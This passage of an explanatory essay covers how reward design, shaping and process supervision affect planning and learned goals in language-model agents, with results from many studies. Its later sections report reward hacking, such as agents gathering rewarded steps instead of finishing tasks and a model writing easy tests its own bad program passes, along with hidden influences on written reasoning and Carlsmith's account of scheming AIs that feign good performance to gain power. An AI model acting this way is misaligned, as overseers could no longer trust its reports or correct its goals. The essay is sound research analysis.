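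They describe a range of ways to produce approval that depend increasingly on outcomes. At the cautious end, the judge asks whether a layout would help if the judge had to finish the project. A less restrictive judge predicts how useful the layout would be if the AI system continued the work. The judge could also consult a prediction market, but its traders might correctly predict that a layout will earn a high reward without revealing that it does so through an exploit. Further along the range, someone completes the project in a simulator and uses the result. At the far end, the judge watches the real project, adds up the rewards and passes them back to each step, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

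The same applies to a judge trained on earlier projects to predict outcomes. If it learns that quick layouts usually lead to rebuilds, it will penalise them in part 1, which gives the policy an incentive to anticipate those rebuilds. The developer may want this, but it restores much of the long horizon. It can also restore the incentive for hidden strategies if the judge has learned to score their early steps highly.

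Developers face a similar choice with the system that assigns subtasks. They can stop rewarding it for the finished program and have a judge approve each assignment instead. But the judge must then work out whether the ten assignments fit together, so more of the planning moves back to the judge.

### Narrow services and the cost of keeping tasks separate

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues proposed building many narrow AI services instead of one general system, an approach they call task restriction. It is meant to make learned search less likely by reducing the variety of situations each system faces.

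Dividing a long project doesn't necessarily have that effect. A database service for clinics, airlines and banks may face as many different situations as a system that builds complete booking programs for clinics alone. Its tasks are shorter but may be just as varied, in which case Hubinger and colleagues' model predicts that search will remain useful. The service may also need to plan within its ten steps if it receives reward only for a working database. Ought places the AI researcher Eric Drexler's vision of AI services between process and outcome supervision, because people understand the role of each service but training within each one depends on outcomes.

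Restricted services also need a coordinator. If people decide how ten narrow services should build the clinic program, those people do the long-range planning. If a general model decides instead, and learns from whether whole projects succeed, it is again being trained on a long, varied task.

Competition may also encourage developers to abandon the divisions. Ought concedes that training a whole system together can almost always improve its performance on any one measure. A developer could start with ten separate services and then train all of them on whether the finished clinic program works. The database service would then get credit for preventing the rebuild in part 9, which is useful, but training would also reward it again for looking that far ahead. The services might come to exchange information in forms that only they can interpret, and then nobody could judge them separately.

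Stuhlmüller and Byun point out that researchers in computer vision and language processing began with more structured systems, then replaced them with networks trained end to end, which performed much better. More recently, DeepSeek's 2025 report on its R1 reasoning model listed step-level judges among the developers' unsuccessful attempts, because steps were hard to define, their correctness was hard to assess, and the model could exploit a learned judge. The developers relied mainly on rewards for correct final answers instead.

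Separate parts can still have practical advantages. In the discussion of Ought's post, one commenter doubted that developers would resist the pressure to train systems as a whole, but suggested that reusable parts might be cheaper. For example, a company could combine a general vision network with a general network for controlling movement instead of training a new system for every robot arm. Another commenter noted that a system selected only for its results in training may behave badly in new conditions, so developers have their own reason to care how it works.

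These advantages are likely to matter most where the final outcome is a poor training signal. A company can find out within hours whether a booking program works, so it can easily train on the finished product, but it can't wait 30 years to train on the effects of a policy. Feedback on the policy has to come from someone's forecast, and training on that feedback rewards a system for looking ahead only as far as the forecast does.

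## How language-model agents are trained on long tasks

Developers of language-model agents combine most of the kinds of help described so far. An agent here is a language model that repeatedly writes some reasoning, calls a tool such as a search engine or a code terminal, and reads the result. Before it first earns a reward for finishing a task, it has usually learned from trillions of tokens of text and from records of other agents working on tasks.

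### From text to finished tasks

Language-model agents are usually pretrained on text, then fine-tuned on demonstrations, then trained with reinforcement learning. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes its training in unusual detail. The team's largest model first learned to predict the next token on 15.1 trillion tokens. It then trained on another 1.9 trillion, which included longer documents and complete records of agents using tools. The team then trained separate copies with reinforcement learning in five domains, such as search and tool use, where a verifier scored the outcome of each attempt. They merged the copies and fine-tuned the result on more demonstrations to fix weaknesses such as trouble with unfamiliar tool formats. The reinforcement learning took 4.7 days, and the final fine-tuning took 8.6 days.

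Imitation therefore comes both before and after training on outcome rewards. Pretraining text is also no longer all written by humans. About 10 trillion tokens of the K2 pretraining data are synthetic, and the largest of the released datasets covers reasoning, planning and games. A model may have been trained on many written-out plans before it receives any reward.

Other developers use different rewards at the last stage. *T1* (2026) describes a command-line agent that trained on dense rewards after fine-tuning. On a benchmark of long tasks, fine-tuning added 4.7 points to its average reward and reinforcement learning added another 4.3. *AgentOmnia* (2026) combines fixed rules with rubrics (lists of criteria for a judge to apply) and adds a curriculum for difficult tasks. NVIDIA trained its Nemotron-3-Super model partly with the method in *PivotRL* (2026), which concentrates on turns where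 sampled attempts have mixed outcomes, because these give the clearest learning signal.

Most developers disclose much less than the K2 Team. *K2-Horizon* notes that even developers who publish a model's parameters rarely share the data and decisions behind it, and *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports that little is publicly known about how developers select training data for agents. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 states that the reasoning models learned to reason through reinforcement learning, but it doesn't specify the rewards. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much intermediate help the most capable agents had during training.

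### Four rewards for planning a trip

Most controlled comparisons use small models. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested four rewards on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent writes a travel itinerary. One hard request is for a seven-day trip for two from Albuquerque to three cities in Texas, with a budget of $5,000, no flights, and rooms that allow smoking. The agent looks up transport, hotels, restaurants and attractions, then submits a plan. A program checks the plan against eight commonsense rules, such as meeting each hotel's minimum stay, and against hard constraints such as the budget. The choices interact, since an expensive hotel in the first city leaves less money for the other two.

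Wu and colleagues started with models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, which almost never produced a valid plan. They fine-tuned these on 1,198 successful attempts by a much larger DeepSeek model, with 9.2 tool calls each on average. Each model then trained on 1,000 new requests with one of these rewards:

- The dense reward adds up all the partial scores, including the share of rules the plan satisfies.
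- The semi-sparse reward is c + h + s, where c is 1 if the plan meets every commonsense rule, h is 1 if it meets every hard constraint, and s is 1 if it does both.
- The success-only reward is s.
- The staged reward is dense for two passes through the data, semi-sparse for two and success-only for the last.

The first three columns of results show the percentage of 1,000 new TravelPlanner requests that each model solved. The last three show average accuracy on seven sets of factual questions, which the model answered with a Wikipedia search tool it had not trained on.

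| Training | Trips, 1.5B | Trips, 3B | Trips, 7B | Questions, 1.5B | Questions, 3B | Questions, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 6.9 | 12.2 | 19.7 | 11.5 | 30.7 | 41.9 |
| Dense | 33.1 | 47.0 | 62.8 | 24.3 | 31.6 | 36.7 |
| Semi-sparse | 30.1 | 48.2 | 58.9 | 25.6 | 34.2 | 42.9 |
| Success only | 33.8 | 46.6 | 60.9 | 21.8 | 31.6 | 38.7 |
| Staged | 34.9 | 49.9 | 57.0 | 16.9 | 35.0 | 41.1 |

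Wu and colleagues conclude that small models need staged guidance, that the largest model does best with the dense reward, and that feedback on the outcome alone is insufficient. The last conclusion is too strong. The success-only reward more than tripled the 7B model's success rate and came within 1.1, 3.3 and 1.9 points of the best reward at the three model sizes. With 1,000 test requests, the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about two points from chance alone.

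There is a good reason to expect small models to need more help. The training method, GRPO, makes eight attempts at each request and gives attempt i the score

A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

If all eight attempts fail, a success-only reward scores them all the same, so the model learns nothing from them. If all requests were equally hard, the success rates after fine-tuning imply that this would happen in about 56% of groups for the 1.5B model, 35% for the 3B model and 17% for the 7B model. A dense reward can still distinguish a plan that breaks one rule from a plan that breaks six.

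But "dense" has an unusual meaning here, because all four rewards arrive after the agent submits its itinerary. Even the dense one doesn't identify which lookup or line of reasoning caused a mistake. It grades the itinerary in more detail but leaves the horizon unchanged. The comparison is therefore little evidence about rewards that arrive throughout a task.

The detailed grade can also change which policy is best. A cautious policy that always meets the commonsense rules but never the hard constraints earns 1 under the semi-sparse reward, even though it never solves the task. A riskier policy that solves the task 30% of the time and otherwise earns nothing averages 0.9.

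On the factual questions, the 7B model did worse after training with the dense reward than after fine-tuning alone. Wu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting from too much task-specific feedback. But the success-only reward also lowered the 7B model's accuracy, and at 1.5B the dense reward did better than both the success-only and staged rewards. No simple relation between density and generalisation fits all three model sizes. The questions also mostly test finding information, so they can't show whether an ability to plan carried over.

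The mix of training requests mattered more than the reward. With the staged reward, the 3B model solved 45.3% of the test requests after training only on easy ones, 25.9% after training only on hard ones, and 49.9% after training on a mixture. This agrees with the earlier evidence that easy examples provide successes for the final reward to reinforce.

### Longer tasks and more frequent rewards

In *ERA*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model that receives images as well as text, and rewarded it during the task. In EB-ALFRED, it carries out household tasks with commands such as "find a HandTowel", and in EB-Manipulation it moves a simulated robot arm. Besides the reward for success, the model earned a subgoal reward the first time it met one of the task's conditions. A third reward shaped its behaviour, for example by penalising commands that the simulator couldn't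 execute.

On types of task the model had not trained on, the two extra rewards raised the success rate from 46% to 60% in EB-ALFRED but by only 2.1 percentage points in the shorter EB-Manipulation. Chen and colleagues conclude that dense rewards matter most for long tasks, which is plausible because it is harder to credit the right action in a longer task. But the two benchmarks differ in much more than length. The subgoals in EB-ALFRED cover the conditions for finishing the task, while the only subgoal in EB-Manipulation is to move the arm near the right object. A better test would compare longer and shorter versions of the same household tasks.

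The household subgoals, like the box reward in Sokoban, record which conditions the agent has met but not how to meet the rest, so the agent still has to work out a sequence of actions. It learned much of what it knows about such sequences from demonstrations. Without them, the model still scored 0% on both benchmarks after reinforcement learning.

### A reward that contains the search

Astorga, Seedat and van der Schaar (2026), in *Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces*, use rewards with far more foresight. They introduce OPT⋆, a family of tasks in which a program can check each step and score the finished answer. On small problems, a solver can also calculate V(s), the score of the best answer still reachable from a partial solution s. The reward for a step from s to s′ is then

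V(s′) − V(s).

Suppose a model has to fill a bag that holds 10 kilograms. Item A weighs 6 kilograms and is worth 9, while B and C each weigh 5 and are worth 7. Item A has the most value per kilogram, but the best choice is B and C, worth 14 together. If the model packs A first, nothing else fits and the best reachable total falls from 14 to 9, so it immediately receives a reward of −5. If it packs B first, it receives 0 because 14 is still reachable.

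This is potential-based shaping with Φ = V* and no discounting. To reward the first item correctly, the solver that supplies the reward has to search for the best way to fill the rest of the bag.

Astorga and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on two kinds of four-step problem. In Knapsack, the model packs a bag, and in Role Assignment, it assigns people suitable roles while avoiding conflicts. They tested it on new problems without the solver. The table shows how often it found an answer close to the best possible, both in a single attempt and in at least one of eight attempts.

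| Training | Knapsack, one attempt | Knapsack, eight | Role Assignment, one attempt | Role Assignment, eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 17.2% | 1.5% | 10.9% |
| Final score only | 7.5% | 34.8% | 10.4% | 44.9% |
| Solver's score for each step | 14.5% | 49.6% | 8.8% | 43.8% |
| Ranking of steps by the solver's scores | 19.2% | 50.0% | 10.5% | 36.7% |

The solver's foresight clearly helped in Knapsack, but in Role Assignment the final score alone worked about as well. These results come from one training run per method, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

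Without the solver, even the best version of the model found the exact optimum in only about 10% of Knapsack attempts. Astorga and colleagues say they aimed to distill reusable heuristics into the model. The scores don't show whether it learned such heuristics or an incomplete search, but either way it didn't acquire all of the solver's ability.

For problems too large for the solver, Astorga and colleagues again used a separate program to do the searching. It explored many of the model's own suggestions, and they then fine-tuned the model to imitate the best solution the program found.

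### Search in the written reasoning

Like the models trained on search traces, a language-model agent can search in the text it writes as well as inside the network. Outcome rewards can act directly on this written search. Suppose two of eight attempts at a TravelPlanner request succeed, and both contain a written comparison of hotels. Under GRPO, each success scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training then makes every token of the successful attempts more likely, including the tokens in the comparison. Over many requests, training will favour writing such comparisons if they help.

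DeepSeek-R1-Zero, described in DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1, is the best-known example. DeepSeek skipped fine-tuning on demonstrations and rewarded a pretrained model only for correct final answers and for following a format. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model also wrote much longer reasoning and began to re-examine earlier steps and explore other approaches. For the released R1 model, DeepSeek added demonstrations before and between stages of reinforcement learning, partly to make the reasoning more readable.

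Training can probably teach a model to search in writing more easily than to search internally. A pretrained model already sometimes writes phrases such as "alternatively", so training can gradually make them more common. The text also stores intermediate results that the network would otherwise have to compute within a single pass. In the path-star experiment, models could learn to look ahead at least 20 steps when they wrote out intermediate steps, but only a few when they didn't.

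If a model can write out the consequences of its choices, better internal lookahead may add little to its reward, so training would mainly encourage search in the written reasoning. This is an inference, since none of these experiments measured search both in the text and inside the network. Limiting the length of the reasoning could move some of the search back inside the network, because the model would have to choose which alternatives are worth writing about.

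Text that looks like a plan may also not have determined the action. To create ERA's demonstrations, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o each recorded action and asked it to write the reasoning for that action, so the resulting plans explain choices already made. Training on them raised success on unseen household tasks from 36% to 49% after reinforcement learning, but a model could learn from them to write a justification without comparing options.

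A model's written reasoning can also leave out what influenced its answer. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), when models used a hint to answer a question, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Researchers can test whether a written comparison affects a model's choice by altering the comparison, much as Bush and colleagues altered plans inside the Sokoban network.

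### New abilities or more frequent ones

Researchers disagree about whether outcome rewards teach models new ways to reason or only make existing ones more frequent. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time before training with outcome rewards, it will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256 attempts. Training that raises the rate to 60% greatly improves pass@1 but hardly changes pass@256.

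In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models did better than the original models with few attempts, but the original models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts grew. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's pretrained model already produced the kind of self-correction that had seemed to emerge in R1-Zero.

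Other evidence suggests that longer or different training can do more. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for over 2,000 steps on varied tasks, and it solved some problems the original model failed on every attempt. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan, Chen and colleagues first taught a model made-up operations on strings of letters. Training it with outcome rewards on combinations of two operations then enabled it to handle longer combinations it had not trained on, but fine-tuning on correct solutions to the same problems did not.

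The Knapsack results fit amplification quite well. After training with the solver's rankings, the model succeeded in 19.2% of single attempts, close to the 17.2% that the untrained model reached when given eight attempts. But the trained model's success rate with eight attempts was much higher, and we don't know whether the untrained model would have matched it with a few hundred.

For long tasks, the distinction between teaching a model new abilities and making its existing ones more reliable matters less than the dispute suggests. A model that gets each of 20 independent steps right half the time finishes about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 97%, it finishes 54% of the time. Training has then made the model able to do a task it couldn't do in practice, even though it could already do each step.

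Something similar may be true of written search. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two small models with outcome rewards on the number game Countdown. The model that already checked its work and backtracked improved much more. The other caught up after fine-tuning on examples of these behaviors, even when the examples ended in wrong answers.

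### What success on a long task leaves open

An agent's success rate can rise without any change in how it plans. In *Remember When It Matters* (2026), the researchers left the acting model unchanged and trained only a helper model, which kept notes and decided when to show them to the acting model. On a set of command-line tasks, the average reward was 0.709 without the helper, 0.693 with an untrained helper and 0.734 with a trained one. *Who Schedules Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which training only the component that predicts what the agent will need to remember raised the overall score from 44.3% to 49.2%.

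ERA shows that memory alone can greatly change an agent's success rate. After fine-tuning, the model succeeded at 2% of unseen household tasks when it had no record of earlier steps, 40% when it could see the previous step, and 47% when the record of that step included its own summary of events so far. Even a policy with perfect foresight would fail if it kept forgetting what it had done. A good score on a long task could therefore come from search, from notes, or from heuristics that work well once the agent has the right information.

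The same caution applies to measurements of task length. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of at least 16 hours, though METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A 50% success rate is also too low for many uses.

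An agent can finish a task that would take a person 16 hours without planning 16 hours ahead. A programming agent can write a function, run a test, fix the error and go on to the next function, so it seldom has to predict more than a few minutes ahead. A developer could measure the agent's foresight by giving it pairs of projects of equal length. In one, any early mistake would be easy to correct, while in the other, as with the clinic's database, an early choice would make a much later step much harder. The developer could then limit the agent's notes and written reasoning in turn to see whether its success on the second project depends on either.

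## How these techniques affect the goals a system learns

Help during training can have different effects on whether a system searches and on what it searches for. The system that rode a simulated bicycle in circles around its starting point needed no foresight, but it still learned to do the wrong thing. The theorem by Malegaonkar and colleagues on when dense rewards need no lookahead applies whether or not those rewards describe what the developer wants. A shaped reward could also leave a network planning as much as before but change the standard by which it compares plans. Less search makes it harder for a system to find new ways to reach a wrong goal, but it doesn't make the goal more likely to be right.

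### Proxy alignment

Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer proxy-aligned if it pursues a stand-in for the training objective that earns a high score in training. Suppose a developer rewards robots for clean floors. One robot learns to maximise the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor. It cleans well in training, but if it later gets the chance, it will scatter the dust again so that it can keep sweeping. Another robot learns to maximise the dust in its vacuum cleaner. It also cleans well in training, but when it later finds a potted plant, it will vacuum up the soil.

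Training may not distinguish between goals that produce the same behaviour, because it scores only what the system does. If pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else does, a system that maximises button presses behaves exactly like one that maximises light. The delay before the reward shows that the reward is for the light rather than the button press, but replacing one system with the other would not improve the score.

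A proxy can also take less computation to pursue than the true objective. A planner whose only goal is final success has to work out, each time it acts, which earlier events lead to success. Training can do this work in advance by giving the planner a goal that already includes those events. Hubinger and colleagues call this "proxy choice as pre-computation". In their example, a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to realise that stubbing a toe slightly reduces its chance of reproducing twenty years later, while a child who dislikes pain avoids the injury without that calculation.

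Planning toward a proxy goal can save computation, but this is worthwhile only if the proxy leads to success fairly reliably. The link needn't be perfect, because the planner can use the saved computation to make better plans. Complex tasks offer larger savings and more possible proxies. A penalty on computing time might discourage search, but because proxies save computation, it could also make any search that does develop more likely to use proxy goals.

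### How a shaping reward supplies the stand-in

A network that compares plans needs a way to score them. In a long task, scoring a plan by its final success means predicting events all the way to the end, and the prediction errors build up. Scoring the plan by an earlier event requires less prediction, but without help the network has to discover from rare successes which earlier events matter.

A developer who adds a shaping reward chooses a quantity that is easy to observe, comes early and usually precedes success. A planner that scores plans by this quantity can earn more reward as soon as it can predict a few steps ahead. Learning how the quantity leads to final success helps only later, once the network can influence the quantity. Hubinger and colleagues expect gradient descent to first build the parts of a network that depend on fewer other parts, so a planner might start with a proxy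 such as this quantity and only later, if at all, acquire the true objective. If the proxy and the true objective hardly ever conflict in training, training puts little pressure on the planner to make that change.

This argument is plausible, but it depends heavily on how often the shaping reward conflicts with the task. In Sokoban, a planner that only counted boxes on targets would often make the level unsolvable, and training would correct it. A shaping reward that almost never conflicts with the task in training is more helpful, but a network can also adopt it as its goal more easily. Whether this does harm depends on whether the shaping reward and the task still agree in new situations.

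### An agent that collects too many keys

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses a maze game in which a mouse collects single-use keys to open chests. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key is useful. The test levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

Suppose that each chest in this game earns 1, the developer adds a shaping reward of 0.2 for each key, and an episode lasts 40 moves. Fetching a key takes 4 moves and opening a chest takes 8. In a training level, the best plan is to fetch all three keys and open three chests, which takes 36 moves. A planner that scores its plans by adding 1 for each chest and w for each key chooses this plan for any positive w, so we can't tell the value of w from its behaviour in training. Early training might push w up, since keys are the only source of reward until the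 agent learns to open chests.

In a test level, the value of w matters a great deal:

| Plan that fits into 40 moves | Score if w = 0.2 | Score if w = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 keys, 3 chests | 3.8 | 7 |
| 6 keys, 2 chests | 3.2 | 8 |
| 8 keys, 1 chest | 2.6 | 9 |
| 10 keys, no chests | 2.0 | 10 |

If w is below 0.5, the planner opens all three chests. If w is above 0.5, it collects all ten keys and opens nothing.

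A potential-based bonus doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the agent gains 0.2 when it picks up a key and loses 0.2 when it spends the key or the episode ends. With no discounting, the bonuses add up to 0, and by the invariance theorem the best policies for the training task stay the same. But a planner with w = 1 already follows a best policy in every training level. The theorem doesn't restrict the score a network calculates internally, or how the network behaves in levels it never trained on.

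This kind of failure doesn't require a shaping reward. In the actual experiment, training never rewarded the keys themselves, but agents still collected too many of them in the test levels unless about 10% of the training levels also had more keys than chests. In a simpler game, where a mouse looks for cheese that is usually on a dish, putting the cheese elsewhere in about 1% of training levels was enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured behaviour, so the surplus keys could reflect either a planner's goal or a habit.

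They also prove that rare conflicts between the proxy and the true goal may not be enough to stop a system from learning the proxy. If returns lie between 0 and 1, and the two conflict in a share α of the training levels, a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly scores on average at most α below the best possible. With α = 0.01, training that gets within 0.01 of the best possible score may still end with that policy.

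A curriculum can make those conflicts more frequent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods that favour levels with high regret, where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. In a game where the cheese is usually in one corner, ordinary training needed about 10% of levels to have it elsewhere, but all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%. But in the game with keys, the most flexible of these methods did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate the best possible return from the agent's own attempts. A curriculum that orders levels only by difficulty does not favour levels with conflicts, and its early stages might contain none.

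### When rewarded steps crowd out the result

An October 2026 experiment shows an agent collecting rewarded steps at the expense of its task. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model to edit movie trailers, with tasks that ranged from choosing shots to adding sound and transitions. One model scored the finished edit, and another judged every turn along the way. The credit for a turn was

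A = A_outcome + λA_process,

where both terms compare the attempt with other attempts at the same task and λ is the weight on the judge's score. In one run, λ stayed at 0.5 for all 50 training updates. In another, it fell to zero between updates 20 and 30.

| Training | Average score | Tool calls per attempt | Images viewed | Attempts cut off by a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 61.4 | 32.2 | 1.5% |
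| Final score only | 0.413 | 52.2 | 84.2 | 0.3% |
| Fixed weight on steps | 0.334 | 165.8 | 143.6 | 44.1% |
| Weight reduced to zero | 0.447 | 99.5 | 129.8 | 6.2% |

With the fixed weight, the judge's scores kept rising while the scores for finished edits fell after update 30. The agent kept gathering evidence and often never submitted an edit. On the shot-selection task it scored 0.482, worse than before training and about the same as selecting every shot (0.478). But on the longest task, even training with the fixed weight worked better than training on the final score alone.

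These results don't show that the agent's underlying goal had changed, because the training reward still favoured the extra inspections. The run with the declining weight is more informative because its rewards for individual steps eventually stopped. Twenty updates later, that agent still made nearly twice as many tool calls as the one trained only on final scores, so some of the habit may have outlasted its reward. But that agent also got the best scores, so the final reward may have sustained the extra calls because they helped.

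The way a developer combines step rewards can make over-collection more likely. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, examined the usual practice of crediting each step with the sum of its own reward and all later ones. Suppose a judge gives 0.5 to each of three opening steps, in which a model thinks about a problem, and −0.8 to the wrong calculation that follows. The first step is then credited with 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7, and the calculation with −0.8. Training on such scores teaches the model to keep thinking and stop calculating, as Cheng, Qiao and colleagues observed.

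They instead gave every step up to the worst one that step's score, which is −0.8 for all four steps here. This greatly reduced the problem, and adding a 10% share of rewards for verified answers reduced it further. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports related exploits, in which models split simple operations into many tiny steps when this raised the average step score, but put a whole solution into one step when a different formula favoured that.

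All these systems exploited a reward that was still in place or had been until recently. To find out whether agents learn to pursue a subgoal for its own sake, researchers would need to train matched agents with and without the subgoal reward, then test them where the subgoal is useless. The key game would suit this test well, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not vary the density of the reward. *From Sparse to Dense* (2025) did, and reports that agents that moved from sparse to dense rewards during training were better at reaching unseen goal positions. This is evidence that they generalised better, but the experiment measured only success at the intended goal and did not test what agents pursue when a subgoal leads away from it.

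### Long episodes and goals that reach beyond them

Training could also affect how far into the future a system's goals extend. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith discusses systems that perform well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. Such a strategy requires a goal that reaches beyond the episode, which Carlsmith defines as the period after an action during which training directly penalises the system for ignoring the action's consequences. If training runs from January to July, this period can't exceed six months, because events after July can't affect training.

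A system can still learn a goal that extends beyond the episode. "Get gold coins within ten minutes" and "get gold coins over all time" may produce the same behaviour in ten-minute episodes. But training penalises the longer-term goal whenever it leads the system to give up coins during the episode for coins afterwards. Carlsmith points out that the same is true of month-long episodes, which put no direct pressure on a system to care about the distant future.

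He still suspects that longer episodes make such goals somewhat more likely. A system trained on long episodes gets used to reasoning about distant consequences and becomes better at predicting them, so less would have to change for it to pursue a goal beyond the episode. He also has an intuition that a system that cares about the next year is more likely to care about the indefinite future than one that cares about the next five minutes, but he calls this intuition very hazy and isn't sure how to justify it.

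What a developer calls an episode may not be one by Carlsmith's definition. He describes an experiment by Krueger and colleagues in which an agent could either take a reward of 1 for itself each day or give 10 to the next day's agent. Agents trained with simple policy-gradient methods learned to take the 1, but some Q-learning agents learned to give about 90% of the time, even though the algorithm was set to ignore rewards on later days. Training might therefore still reward plans that span several parts of the clinic project, even if the project is divided into ten separate episodes. Shaping rewards don't shorten the episode in Carlsmith's sense either, as long as the final result still affects the credit for early actions.

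### Training for long tasks through short ones

A company that wants a system to maximise profit over a year can't wait a year for each training result. It could reward the system for each short piece of work that a supervisor thinks will increase the year's profit. According to Carlsmith, the system might then care only about the supervisor's next assessment, or it might come to care about long-term profit itself. If the supervisor judges accurately and is hard to manipulate, a system with either goal can earn about the same reward.

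Short training episodes therefore don't guarantee short-term goals, because even under MONA an overseer who thinks ahead can reward behaviour that fits a long-term goal. Carlsmith adds that forecasts may be less precise than observed outcomes. A supervisor may see that a plan would be profitable but miss that it would also cause serious harm, so training could instil a worse long-term goal than the supervisor intended.

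Carlsmith thinks the arrangement could be considerably safer if the system cares only about the next assessment. He imagines someone who wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically within a year, and who can recognise good next steps but can't think of them. A system that cares only about approval for its next suggestion could help this person reach the goal without having a year-long goal of its own. This fails if nobody can check the steps or if developers can't control which goal training produces. Carlsmith also worries that someone could fairly easily turn such a system into a long-term optimizer, and that training long-term planners directly might work better.

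### The case for specifying the steps

According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), rewarding only the final state leaves the intermediate steps unconstrained and lets agents find degenerate shortcuts. In Farquhar and colleagues' programming experiment, for example, ordinary training taught a model to write easy tests that its own bad program could pass. A judge who looked at each step could have penalised the easy tests directly. More detailed feedback can also distinguish between goals that earn the same final score. For instance, penalising the cleaning robot whenever it spreads dust would discourage the goal of sweeping as often as possible.

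More detailed rewards also give a system more to exploit. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) suggests that dense rewards can keep a model's intermediate reasoning in line with the final objective, but that every added reward gives a policy something else to exploit, so sparse rewards are harder to hack. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if a judge rewards steps for looking plausible, a policy may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

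Demonstrations have a different advantage because they contain no separate reward to collect and show how people get results as well as the results themselves. If the programmers in a set of recordings never delete a failing test to make their program pass, training a model to imitate them does not encourage it to do so. But demonstrations can also leave the goal ambiguous. In the maze where every door is red, even detailed recordings would fit both possible goals.

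How closely feedback specifies the intended behaviour therefore depends more on what it rewards or penalises than on how often it is given. A bonus for every inspection or key encourages a system to accumulate them, whereas a penalty for deleting tests discourages a particular shortcut without giving the system anything to accumulate. Neither guarantees that the system will pursue the intended goal in new situations, so training also needs to include tasks where following the proxy fails.
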